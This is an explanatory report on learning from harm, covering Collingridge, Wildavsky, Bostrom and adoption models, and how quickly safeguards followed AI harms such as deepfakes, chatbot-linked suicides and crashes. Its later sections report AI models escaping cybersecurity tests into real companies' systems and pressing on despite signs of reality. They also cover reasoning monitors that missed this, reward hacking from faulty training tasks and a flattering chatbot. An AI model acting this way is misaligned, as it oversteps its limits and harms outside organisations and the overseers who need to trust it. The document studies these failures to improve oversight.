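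## Arguments and models about learning from harm

Late safeguards and needless ones both lead to deaths, so whether to wait depends on what people can learn by waiting and whether they can still act on it afterwards. Political scientists, philosophers and economists have argued about this for decades. Much of their disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether society can go back after adopting a technology and whether people can discover its harms without using it widely.

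### Collingridge's control dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that a technology's harmful effects are hard to avoid because people seldom learn about them in time to change the technology. A new technology is cheap to change, but nobody knows what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, changing it has become slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is a good example of this. In 1925 Ethyl could suspend sales for months without causing drivers much trouble. By 1965, when Clair Patterson exposed the flaw in the industry's evidence, carmakers had designed a generation of engines around the fuel.

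Collingridge blamed this loss of control on entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and large scale. A company that gives up a technology on its own loses customers to its rivals, and the owner of a huge plant that took ten years to build will be reluctant to scrap it. The legal study *Social Control of Technological Risks* emphasises the groups that form around a technology and want it to continue.

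He wanted people to choose technologies they could correct later, even if another option looked slightly better at the time. He did not think that trying harder to predict the effects would solve the problem. Several small power stations of different types, for example, are easier to replace than one very large one. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling connect his work with incrementalism, the idea that governments should take small, correctable steps.

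The historical cases support the second half of the dilemma better than the first. People gave early, correct warnings about asbestos, X-rays and leaded petrol, so the problem was often weak or unwelcome evidence rather than complete ignorance. The dilemma is also about controlling a technology, which is different from controlling the damage. American companies stopped making PCBs fairly easily once they had to, but nobody could remove the PCBs already in the sea.

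### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Four days after the Three Mile Island accident began, Aaron Wildavsky wrote to *American Scientist* to defend risk-taking. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) argued that nobody can do anything new if they must first guarantee that it will not go wrong. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, he argued, and they improve because people use them and find the faults. A later book of his supplied some of the 88 alleged false alarms.

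He also argued that the harms that might happen are endless compared with those that have happened, so a society that guards against all of them will have few resources left for the one it failed to imagine. A hundred precautions that each cost 1% of national income would use up all of it.

Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), developed this into a choice between anticipation (preventing harm) and resilience (learning from harm and recovering from it). In an Econlib article, he and Adam Wildavsky write that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how likely it is and what would prevent it without making things worse. They say resilience needs wealth, knowledge, energy and good organisation, which are useful against almost any problem.

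The evidence is mostly that rich countries are healthier than poor ones and have become safer while adopting many hazardous technologies. The Econlib article repeats an estimate that a 15% rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. The estimate probably overstates the effect of income, because ill health also makes people poorer. In a friendly review also titled *Searching for Safety*, Katzman (1988) accepted that wealth had made people safer on average but pointed out that people in Utah lived longer than people in richer Nevada.

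Wildavsky allowed more exceptions than his reputation suggests. In the 1979 letter he wrote that leaving everything to resilience would overload a society's ability to respond, and that people should guard against the most likely or most dangerous harms. He would have limited nuclear power if it had looked likely to dominate the energy supply, because a country needs something to fall back on. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that a society so fragile that the slightest error could lead to catastrophe would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover.

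According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the 1988 book also recommends anticipation when people can predict the change and know what to do about it. If either condition is missing, it calls for relying more on resilience. It advises people to "sample the unknown in small doses", which is much more cautious than letting a technology spread everywhere at once.

Short thought the book still went too far. Wildavsky had reasoned that since society keeps getting safer despite new hazards, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. But many of those "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered, often through public health monitoring that governments had already set up, so anticipation deserves some credit for the improvement. Short also doubted that companies could be relied on to learn from their errors when hiding them was cheaper,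 and objected that the people harmed by a trial are often not the ones who benefit.

Steamboats are about the best historical case for Wildavsky's argument, since builders and engineers made them much safer before Congress passed an effective law. But that took decades, during which many people died, and it was possible because each explosion destroyed one boat and left the others running.

### Bostrom on errors that nobody survives

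The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* considered disasters that would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its future. He argued that trial and error cannot work for such disasters, because people can limit the damage and learn from it only if some of them survive with a future worth protecting. Instead, people would have to foresee new threats and be willing to pay for prevention before any such disaster had happened.

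Bostrom also thought that experience with ordinary hazards was poor preparation for those from which humanity might not recover. People's instincts and institutions developed in response to hazards such as epidemics, wars and industrial accidents, which were terrible but from which humanity as a whole recovered. One of his suggestions was to change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them.

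The central claim is hard to dispute because it follows almost directly from the definition, though people can disagree about which technologies belong in this class. The argument also allows for learning from smaller failures before a large one, as governments did from nuclear near misses.

Wildavsky and Bostrom agree that people should try to prevent some disasters. But Wildavsky favors anticipation only when the harm is predictable and a remedy is known, which is least likely for a technology that has never failed badly. Following his rule would therefore mean relying on resilience in some cases where, if Bostrom is right, it cannot work. Bostrom's approach is hard to apply because people can imagine many catastrophes and have no past examples to help them choose which to prevent.

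Tests can sometimes get around both problems, as they did for recombinant DNA, but only if the test is safe and resembles real use closely enough.

### Why faster progress can be a reason to wait

Economists have tried to make these arguments more exact. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. The new technology might lead to a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. The damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

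People in this model learn only from the passage of time. Each year without a disaster makes them a little more confident that none is coming:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Here μ is the probability that a disaster will ever happen, and λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is going to happen. If μ starts at 20% and the average wait would be 20 years, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

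A sector should switch to the new technology when

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)]

O and N, the qualities of the old and new technologies, grow at rates g_O and g_N. The new technology's output in the sector is αN, and its damage after a disaster is δN. The chance that the sector cannot switch back is η, and ρ is the discount rate, which measures how much less people value future output. The left side is the gain from switching this year. The right side is the expected loss, which is the chance that a disaster arrives and the sector gets stuck, multiplied by the value of everything it would then lose.

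Surprisingly, the last term means that faster improvement can strengthen the case for a short delay. Suppose the damage exceeds the benefit and the discount rate is 4%. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, each unit of yearly net damage counts as 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 units over all future years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, each unit counts as 500. Faster improvement also increases the benefits, but a short delay gives up only a few years of them, while the damage continues forever if a sector gets stuck with the technology.

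Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the old technology improves by 2% a year, half of the sectors would get stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. In this example, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

These numbers depend heavily on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate. At 3.2% growth, a unit of damage would count as 125 units, much nearer the slower case. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, because faster improvement is then a reason to adopt sooner. Even with large damages, faster growth can speed up adoption in the early years, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner.

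Companies in this model adopt the technology too early because they count only the damage that falls on them. A tax on using it can correct this if the government sets a different rate for each sector. A single rate may not be enough, because the sectors that do the most harm to society may be those where companies lose the least. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. The government could then let low-damage sectors adopt the technology freely and make the others wait.

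### Why it can be better to adopt faster

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, got a different answer by changing the assumption about learning. In his main model, people can discover a harm only by using the technology, and more use makes discovery more likely.

There are two periods. Full use brings a benefit b in each one and, if the technology is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The probability that it is harmful is μ. If people use the technology at a fraction x of its full scale in the first period and it is harmful, they discover this with probability x. Suppose first that they can stop using it afterwards. Full use from the start is worthwhile when

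b − μd + β(1 − μ)b > 0

where β is the weight people give to the second period. The first two terms are the expected result in the first period. The last term is the benefit in the second period if the technology proves harmless. There is no matching loss, because people would stop using a harmful technology. Rearranging gives

μ < (1 + β)b/(d + βb)

(The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs give a plus.)

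With the invented values b = 1, d = 4 and β = 0.9, people who can't learn from using the technology should use it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If they can learn from using it, the limit rises to 39%. At a 28% chance of harm, for example, they should expect to lose 0.12 in the first period and gain 0.65 in the second, so the expected gain outweighs the expected loss.

Now suppose that they cannot reduce their use later. If they plan to expand to full use unless they discover harm, the expected result is

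(x + β)(b − μd) + βμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

With the same numbers and a 28% chance of harm, the best choice is about 42% of full use. That gives people a reasonable chance of discovering the harm while limiting the part they can never undo. At a 30% chance, they should not use the technology at all. But learning makes optimists more careful. People who put the chance of harm at 20% should adopt the technology fully if they can learn nothing, but start at about 69% of full use if they can learn by using it.

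Gans compared this with "lab learning", in which people can discover harm without adopting the technology. The table gives the effect of each kind of learning on early adoption, compared with having no way to learn.

| How people learn | If they can go back | If they cannot go back |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and moderate pessimists try a little |
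| Without using it | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists do not change |

The two papers therefore disagree mainly about where knowledge comes from. Some hazards can be found only after a technology is widely used. For example, the 1976 swine flu vaccine caused paralysis so rarely that a trial with 10,000 people would most likely have missed it. Gans thinks laboratory tests are also less reliable when the effects depend on how people behave, as with AI in schools, where pupils may lose motivation at first but later find new ways to learn.

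However, his model assumes no delay between use and harm, so full use in the first period reveals any harm before the second period begins. Faster adoption helps people learn of a harm sooner only if the harm appears quickly. If people had used ten times as much asbestos in the 1930s, most of the mesothelioma cases would still have taken decades to appear, and there would have been far more of them.

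Stopping the use of a harmful technology also requires an alternative to switch to. Gans notes that military needs shaped the early choice of nuclear reactor designs, and that the industry then became locked into those designs. He suggests funding several kinds of AI, including ones the market neglects, so that a regulator has alternatives if the leading kind turns out to be harmful. Collingridge recommended something similar.

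### Learning by doing and by waiting

In practice, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale back down. The company learns in both ways, and some side effects may become visible only after both scaling and time. It is more willing to take risks than society would like, because it gets a larger share of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

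The regulator first works out the path that it would choose if it ran the technology itself:

maximise E[Σ βᵗ⁻¹ V(μₜ, ℓₜ)], with ℓₜ ≥ ℓₜ₋₁

Here ℓₜ is the scale of the technology in period t, μₜ is the current belief about whether it is good or bad, and V is the expected benefit to society in that period. The condition that ℓ can never fall represents irreversibility. The regulator then caps the scale in each period at this path and revises the path as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit.

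They prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows and whatever risk-loving preferences it has. A company that wants to go faster than society would like, but chooses to stay below the limit, has probably learned something worrying, so the regulator has no reason to push it. They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is the only policy that offers that guarantee and that the regulator would still want to follow later.

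Waiting to expand a technology can be valuable because people can still halt it if research reveals a harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that expanding a year early brings a benefit of 1, and that there is a 10% chance that next year's research will reveal a permanent harm of 20. Waiting gives up the benefit of 1 but prevents an average loss of 2, so it is worthwhile. If people could undo the harm with a total loss of only 5, waiting would prevent an average loss of 0.5, which is less than the benefit it gives up. If only expansion could reveal the harm, waiting a year would prevent nothing unless people used the time to prepare.

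Preparation is another reason to go slowly. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model so that people can make a bad technology good by developing safeguards, which is harder at large scale. Their work does not establish where a real government should set the limit or how to enforce it. They also think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because people have learned a lot from continued scaling and it has not caused significant harm so far.

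### The race between the lag and the window

None of these models includes the time a government takes to respond after it learns of a harm. Reactive learning can prevent irreversible damage only if a safeguard starts working before the damage becomes irreversible. Let R be the date when people can first recognise the harm, E the date of an effective countermeasure, and I the date of the first irreversible harm. Then E must come before I, and subtracting R from both gives

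E − R < I − R

The left side is the response lag and the right side is the window. This assumes people can recognise the first serious harm when it happens. If they cannot, both sides should start from the first serious harm instead, so that the lag includes the years when nobody noticed.

The length of the window depends on whether the irreversible harm is to a person, a population or the whole world. The window closes when the damage becomes unavoidable, which can be long before it appears. Someone who breathed asbestos in 1960 and fell ill in 2000 needed protection in 1960. In such cases the window can be negative, meaning that any response to visible harm comes too late to prevent the damage.

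Suppose that people can recognise a harm when the total damage reaches D_R, and that it becomes irreversible at D_I. If the damage grows by a constant amount h each year, the window is

W = (D_I − D_R)/h

If the damage grows exponentially at a rate g, the window is

W = ln(D_I/D_R)/g

which is the number of doublings between the two levels multiplied by the time each doubling takes.

All the numbers in the next table are invented. In the first row, people recognise the harm at 10 units of damage, and it becomes irreversible at 100. The damage either grows by 3 units a year or doubles every nine years, and in both cases it takes about 30 years to go from 10 units to 100. Each later row changes one thing from the first.

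| Invented case | Window with constant growth | Window with exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 years | 30 years |
| People recognise the harm at 1 unit | 33 years | 60 years |
| Damage becomes irreversible at 1,000 units | 330 years | 60 years |
| Damage grows twice as fast | 15 years | 15 years |

With a response lag of 20 years, reactive learning works in the starting case for both constant and exponential growth. With a lag of 40 years it fails for both, and total damage reaches 130 units with constant growth and about 218 with exponential growth.

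Better monitoring helps far more when harm grows exponentially. Recognising the harm at a tenth of the original level adds only three years to the window with constant growth, but doubles it with exponential growth. Exponential harm is also easier to underestimate. Twenty years into the 30-year window, the damage is still less than half the irreversible level, so an official could easily think there was plenty of time left.

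An average lag can be misleading too. Suppose that lags of 5, 10, 20 and 40 years are equally likely. The average is under 19 years, but the safeguard would still come too late one time in four if the window is 30 years, and half the time if it is 15. A government that relies on reactive learning needs to know how often the lag is longer than the window, which depends most on the slowest cases.

Slowing a technology down lengthens the window, but it can also lengthen the lag if evidence comes only from use. Suppose the window is 30 years and the lag is 36, made up of 16 years to gather evidence from use and 20 to make and enforce a rule. Halving the speed of growth doubles the window to 60 years and the time to gather evidence to 32. The rule still takes 20 years, so the lag becomes 52 years and the safeguard arrives in time. If gathering evidence had taken all 36 years, the lag would have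 doubled to 72 years and the safeguard would still have arrived too late.

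## How quickly safeguards have followed harms from AI

AI companies have usually changed their products within days or weeks of a public scandal, but general rules have come 19 months to nine years after the first harm. There is no good evidence yet that any of these rules has reduced the harm it targets. Several are only months old, and hardly anyone was counting these harms before the rules were introduced.

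| Harm | First serious harm | First company fix | First binding rule | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | December 2017 | Reddit closes a forum, February 2018 | Virginia, July 2019 (US-wide, May 2025; EU ban on apps, December 2026) | None, and some counts rose steeply |
| Chatbots linked to suicide | Early 2023 | Crisis messages, spring 2023 | New York, November 2025 | Better replies in one company's tests, no count of deaths |
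| Self-driving test cars | March 2018 | Uber stops testing within a day | US crash reporting, June 2021 | Low injury rates at another company, for which the rule may deserve no credit |
| Overly flattering chatbot | None clearly dated (released April 2025) | Withdrawn after three days | None | The update went, but flattery persisted |
| Models entering companies' systems during tests | January 2026, if it counts | Tests paused, July 2026 | None written for it | Fewer harmful actions in simulations |

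The last two rows fit the definition of first serious harm only loosely, since nobody has clearly tied a death, grave injury or large loss to either.

### Sexual deepfakes

Deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos produced with AI. In late 2017 a Reddit user began posting pornographic deepfakes with the faces of famous actresses, and the news site Motherboard reported on them that December. Reddit closed its main deepfake forum, which had roughly 90,000 members, in February 2018. A website for pornographic deepfakes opened the same month, became the largest of its kind and stayed online for seven years. The research company Deeptrace counted about 8,000 deepfake videos online at the end of 2018 and nearly 15,000 by the following autumn, almost all of them pornographic.

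The starting date is debatable. In April 2018 the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub was targeted with a pornographic deepfake, and she later wrote that the stress had put her in hospital. This may be the first clear case of serious injury to a particular person, but starting from her case would shorten the delays by only four months.

Virginia made it a crime to share such images in July 2019, about 19 months after the Motherboard article. A federal ban did not follow until May 2025, by which time schoolchildren were using free apps to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. Snapchat took about nine months to remove one of a 14-year-old girl in Texas, and acted only after Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill that became the federal ban, the Take It Down Act, in June 2024.

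The US Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also gave platforms a year to prepare to remove such images on request. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove the images, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that platforms must make "reasonable efforts" to find the copies, and that nobody is yet sure what this means.

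The FTC opened a complaints website on the day the duty began and warned a dozen companies the next day. According to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026), these companies offer tools that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The FTC told them that they appeared to give victims no way to request removal, and that fines could reach $53,088 per violation. The Act does not ban the tools, so a company could apparently keep selling them and comply with this part of the law by removing pictures on request.

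The European Union banned AI tools that undress people in photographs after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. According to Techdirt, a technology blog, Musk played along with the trend before warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal images would face consequences. X restricted the feature in January 2026, within about two weeks of the first wide publicity.

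European legislators already had a suitable bill before them, as the US Senate did when the *Moselle* exploded. The Commission had proposed changes to the EU's AI Act in November 2025, mainly to simplify it, and legislators added the ban while negotiating. They reached a deal on 7 May 2026 (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July with a grace period (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)*), and the ban has applied since 2 December, 11 months after the Grok scandal and nine years after the first reports of deepfake pornography.

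The ban may change less than its wording suggests. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the amendment, says that most AI companies already try to prevent such images and so will have little to pay. If she is right, most of the benefit must come from companies that do not try, and the ban is hardest to enforce against them. The article also reports that Grok was still producing sexualised deepfakes of famous women, and that authorities still lacked some of the powers needed for enforcement.

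Courts can also strike down a rule. Minnesota passed its own ban on nudification in 2026, and xAI sued to block it. Techdirt has no sympathy for Grok or nudification apps but thinks the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. If the judges agree, the state will lose this safeguard.

The few available figures show the harm growing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images and gets them removed, identified 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Better searching may explain some of that rise, but surely not most of it. The American removal duty and the European ban both came later, so these figures cannot show whether either works.

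### Chatbots and suicide

In early 2023 a Belgian man killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. The app's maker added a message directing users in distress to a helpline, but journalists found soon afterwards that the chatbot could still give dangerous responses.

Later cases involved teenagers. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters. His mother sued that October, and the company announced new protections for young users the same week. It did not bar under-18s from open-ended conversations until November 2025, 21 months after the boy's death. A 16-year-old in California died in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in late August, and the company introduced parental controls about five weeks later.

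The companies introduced new protections soon after the lawsuits, but the first ones came about eight months after the death in the Florida case and more than five months after the death in the Californian one. The companies may not have known about the deaths until the families' lawyers contacted them. But they had records of the conversations, while a drug company investigating a patient's death would have no comparable records.

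New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. A similar California law, with extra protections for children, followed in January 2026. The first binding rule came about two years and eight months after the Belgian case. For drugs, the median time from the first reported death to withdrawal was one to two years.

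Nobody knows whether these safeguards have reduced deaths. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations in a given week that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company also said that in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, its newer model gave about half as many bad answers as GPT-4o, which many users had been talking to. That is encouraging, but the tests didn't measure what happened to users.

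Individual deaths cannot settle the question either. At the world's average suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, some 72,000 of those 800 million people would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. The same difficulty arose in 1976, when three elderly people died by coincidence after their swine flu vaccinations. Chat records are better evidence than timing alone, because they can show a chatbot discouraging someone from seeking help. But researchers would have to compare large groups of users to estimate how many lives a safeguard saves. From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services, but those reports will not count deaths.

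### The Uber crash and the reporting order

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software repeatedly changed how it classified her and was not able to predict that a pedestrian would cross there. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for when Uber's self-driving system was in control. The safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone.

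Uber stopped all its road tests almost immediately, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test eight days later. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, at lower speeds and with two employees in each car.

A general rule took much longer. In June 2021, three years and three months after Herzberg's death, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, with the most serious reported within a day of learning of them. Uber had sold its self-driving business by then. The order also covered systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which had been involved in a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, so for driver assistance the delay was five years.

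Crash reports give officials something to check, though they do not prevent crashes. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within about three weeks of the crash, and the federal auto safety regulator later fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reporting.

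The order also produced data that outsiders can use. Researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, compared its reported crashes over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers on similar roads, and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Even if the company's comparison somewhat favors its cars, they seem much safer for pedestrians than ordinary traffic. The reporting order is probably not the reason, because Waymo had been cautious long before 2021. In 2025 the agency extended the one-day reporting deadline to five days.

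### A flattering model, withdrawn after three days

The fastest fix in this section was OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update it had released on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and agreed with almost anything they told it. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and supporting a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished about a day later.

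OpenAI attributed the flattery to giving users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more weight in training, since people tend to reward agreement. Before the release, some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because a trial with ordinary users had gone well and it had no specific test for flattery. As with ozone, the warning came before the harm, but this time it came from the company's own testers.

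OpenAI withdrew the model quickly because ChatGPT runs on the company's own computers, where it could replace the model for everyone at once. Developers cannot do this with software that people have downloaded. In June 2019 the maker of DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of women into fake nudes, took it down within days of the first press report, but copies continued to circulate.

The withdrawal restored the previous version of GPT-4o, which was also prone to flattery. The Californian teenager had died two weeks before the April update, so he had been using the older version. Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model that August, so many users protested that it brought the old one back for paying customers within days.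 GPT-4o had become hard to withdraw after little more than a year of use, an example of Collingridge's control dilemma. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Models that entered real companies' systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic, Meta and Google made similar disclosures over the next two months.

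| Company | When it happened | When somebody found it | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January 2026 | August | September |
| Meta, one incident | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August |
| Google, three incidents | May 2026 | Late July | 18 September |

All eight happened during tests of how well the models could break into computers. The tests came from the same outside company, Irregular. Anthropic's models were looking for hidden information belonging to a fictional organisation and were told that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet available. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), one model gained access to a real company's database. Another published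 harmful software, which ran on 15 outside systems in the hour or so before it was taken down.

These incidents went unnoticed for months. Anthropic had complete records of what its models did but had generally checked only a sample of them. It began searching 141,006 test runs two days after OpenAI's announcement and found the first three incidents within a day. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The long delays for asbestos came from a disease that took decades to appear, whereas these incidents could have been found earlier by searching the records.

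Anthropic's first search missed one incident, the January break-in. The company found it in overlooked test runs while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million of them, a model reviewed those, and the company found nothing else as serious.

Google's delay was in informing the public, which waited about seven weeks. Irregular said in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) that it had notified the relevant companies in late July. Google confirmed its incidents on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. The affected companies may have heard earlier, since Google said its staff had contacted them. Meta announced its incident on 5 August, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a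 third-party company during testing*, and promised a full report once it had finished investigating.

In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access, and some of them targeted real people and organisations. The institute said it contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). That hour does not include the time the models were active before the discovery.

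### What the companies changed, and whether it worked

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and had restarted them with new precautions by the end of August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes these precautions. An automated monitor now watches for a model trying to leave its test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. Outside testers must normally keep the internet disconnected, confirm this before each test, and check that the exercise can be solved, because models facing an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. Prompts should also tell a model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is none. Google said it had worked with its testing partner on changes, and Irregular said it had fixed all known problems on its side.

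Anthropic's explanation changed while these fixes were going in. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it considered this too generous to the models. Researchers reran one of them, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the record with clearer signs that its surroundings were real. It became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

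In the sequence of dates used for metamizole, the countermeasure therefore came slightly before the cause was accepted. That seems to have been sensible here, because disconnecting the internet helps whichever explanation is right, and waiting until September would have left the tests either stopped or unsafe. It is less clear what to do about the biased reasoning itself.

Anthropic suspects that faulty training tasks contributed, especially ones that a model can pass by cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, misbehaving more than the company's released models did. This shows that faulty tasks can produce such behaviour, but not that they caused these incidents. Anthropic had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month that spring, before it knew of any break-in, and had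 found problems in more than 10% of the tasks.

There is some evidence that newer models behave better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models. The later models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear how they would act on the real internet. The new monitors that block actions caught the behaviour reliably in tests. Other monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them, too, to classify the environment as simulated.

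These are still a company's tests of its own products, though METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to staff and records. An end to the incidents would also be weak evidence that the safeguards work. Anthropic found only seven harmful runs, and its first search alone covered 141,006, so a year without another could easily be luck if the company runs fewer of the risky tests.

### Laws and commitments made in 2025 and 2026

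Several public measures arrived in the months around these disclosures, but the dates of at least two show that they were not responses. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York also passed its RAISE Act in 2025. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

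The governor of Illinois signed a similar law in July 2026, the month of the first disclosures, so its drafting must have begun earlier. The law requires yearly independent audits of large developers starting in 2028, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls it the first state law to do so.

On 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The incidents may have contributed to the accord, but the timing does not prove it, and governments had many other reasons to act on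 AI that year.

Even an excellent set of audits would be an unproven countermeasure. The steamboat inspections of 1838 also seemed well designed but worked poorly in practice.

### How well anyone can date a first harm

The earliest known dates of harm from AI keep getting earlier. Until September 2025, the boy in Florida seemed to be the first teenager whose death a family blamed on Character.AI. Then a lawsuit revealed that a 13-year-old girl in Colorado had died in November 2023, three months before him. The date of Anthropic's first known break-in moved from April back to January in about six weeks. Each revision lengthens the delay between harm and safeguard, and there is no reason to think the revisions are over.

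*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) attributes such problems to the lack of a standard system for tracking what AI does once people are using it. Developers know far more than regulators about how their models behave, and some treat that knowledge as a trade secret. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely mostly on news stories, so they tend to give the date when a journalist heard about a harm. Existing law lets American agencies recall some dangerous AI products, but they often lack the information to do so.

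Gailmard and colleagues propose adverse-event reporting, which doctors and drug companies already use to report suspected side effects. A law setting up such a system has to specify which events count, what a report contains, who must file it and how soon, who may see it, and what the penalties are for not complying. The American crash order sets most of these rules for automated cars, which is why regulators could fine Cruise for its omission. Gailmard and colleagues would make reports compulsory only for a short list of severe harms and leave the rest voluntary, since a vague duty to report everything could overwhelm officials with poor data.

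The threshold for mandatory reporting matters a good deal for near misses. California's law defines most critical incidents by death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would probably not have to report its four incidents under this definition, because nobody was hurt and the company found no attempt at concealment. In aviation and nuclear power, near misses have been some of the most useful warnings. A voluntary channel would record near misses in AI only if companies chose to use it, as Anthropic did within six days of its first discoveries and Google apparently did not.

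Reporting deadlines also start on the day a company learns of an incident. A deadline of 72 hours or 15 days would not have revealed the January break-in any sooner, because nobody at Anthropic knew about it until August. A duty to search the records regularly would have helped more.

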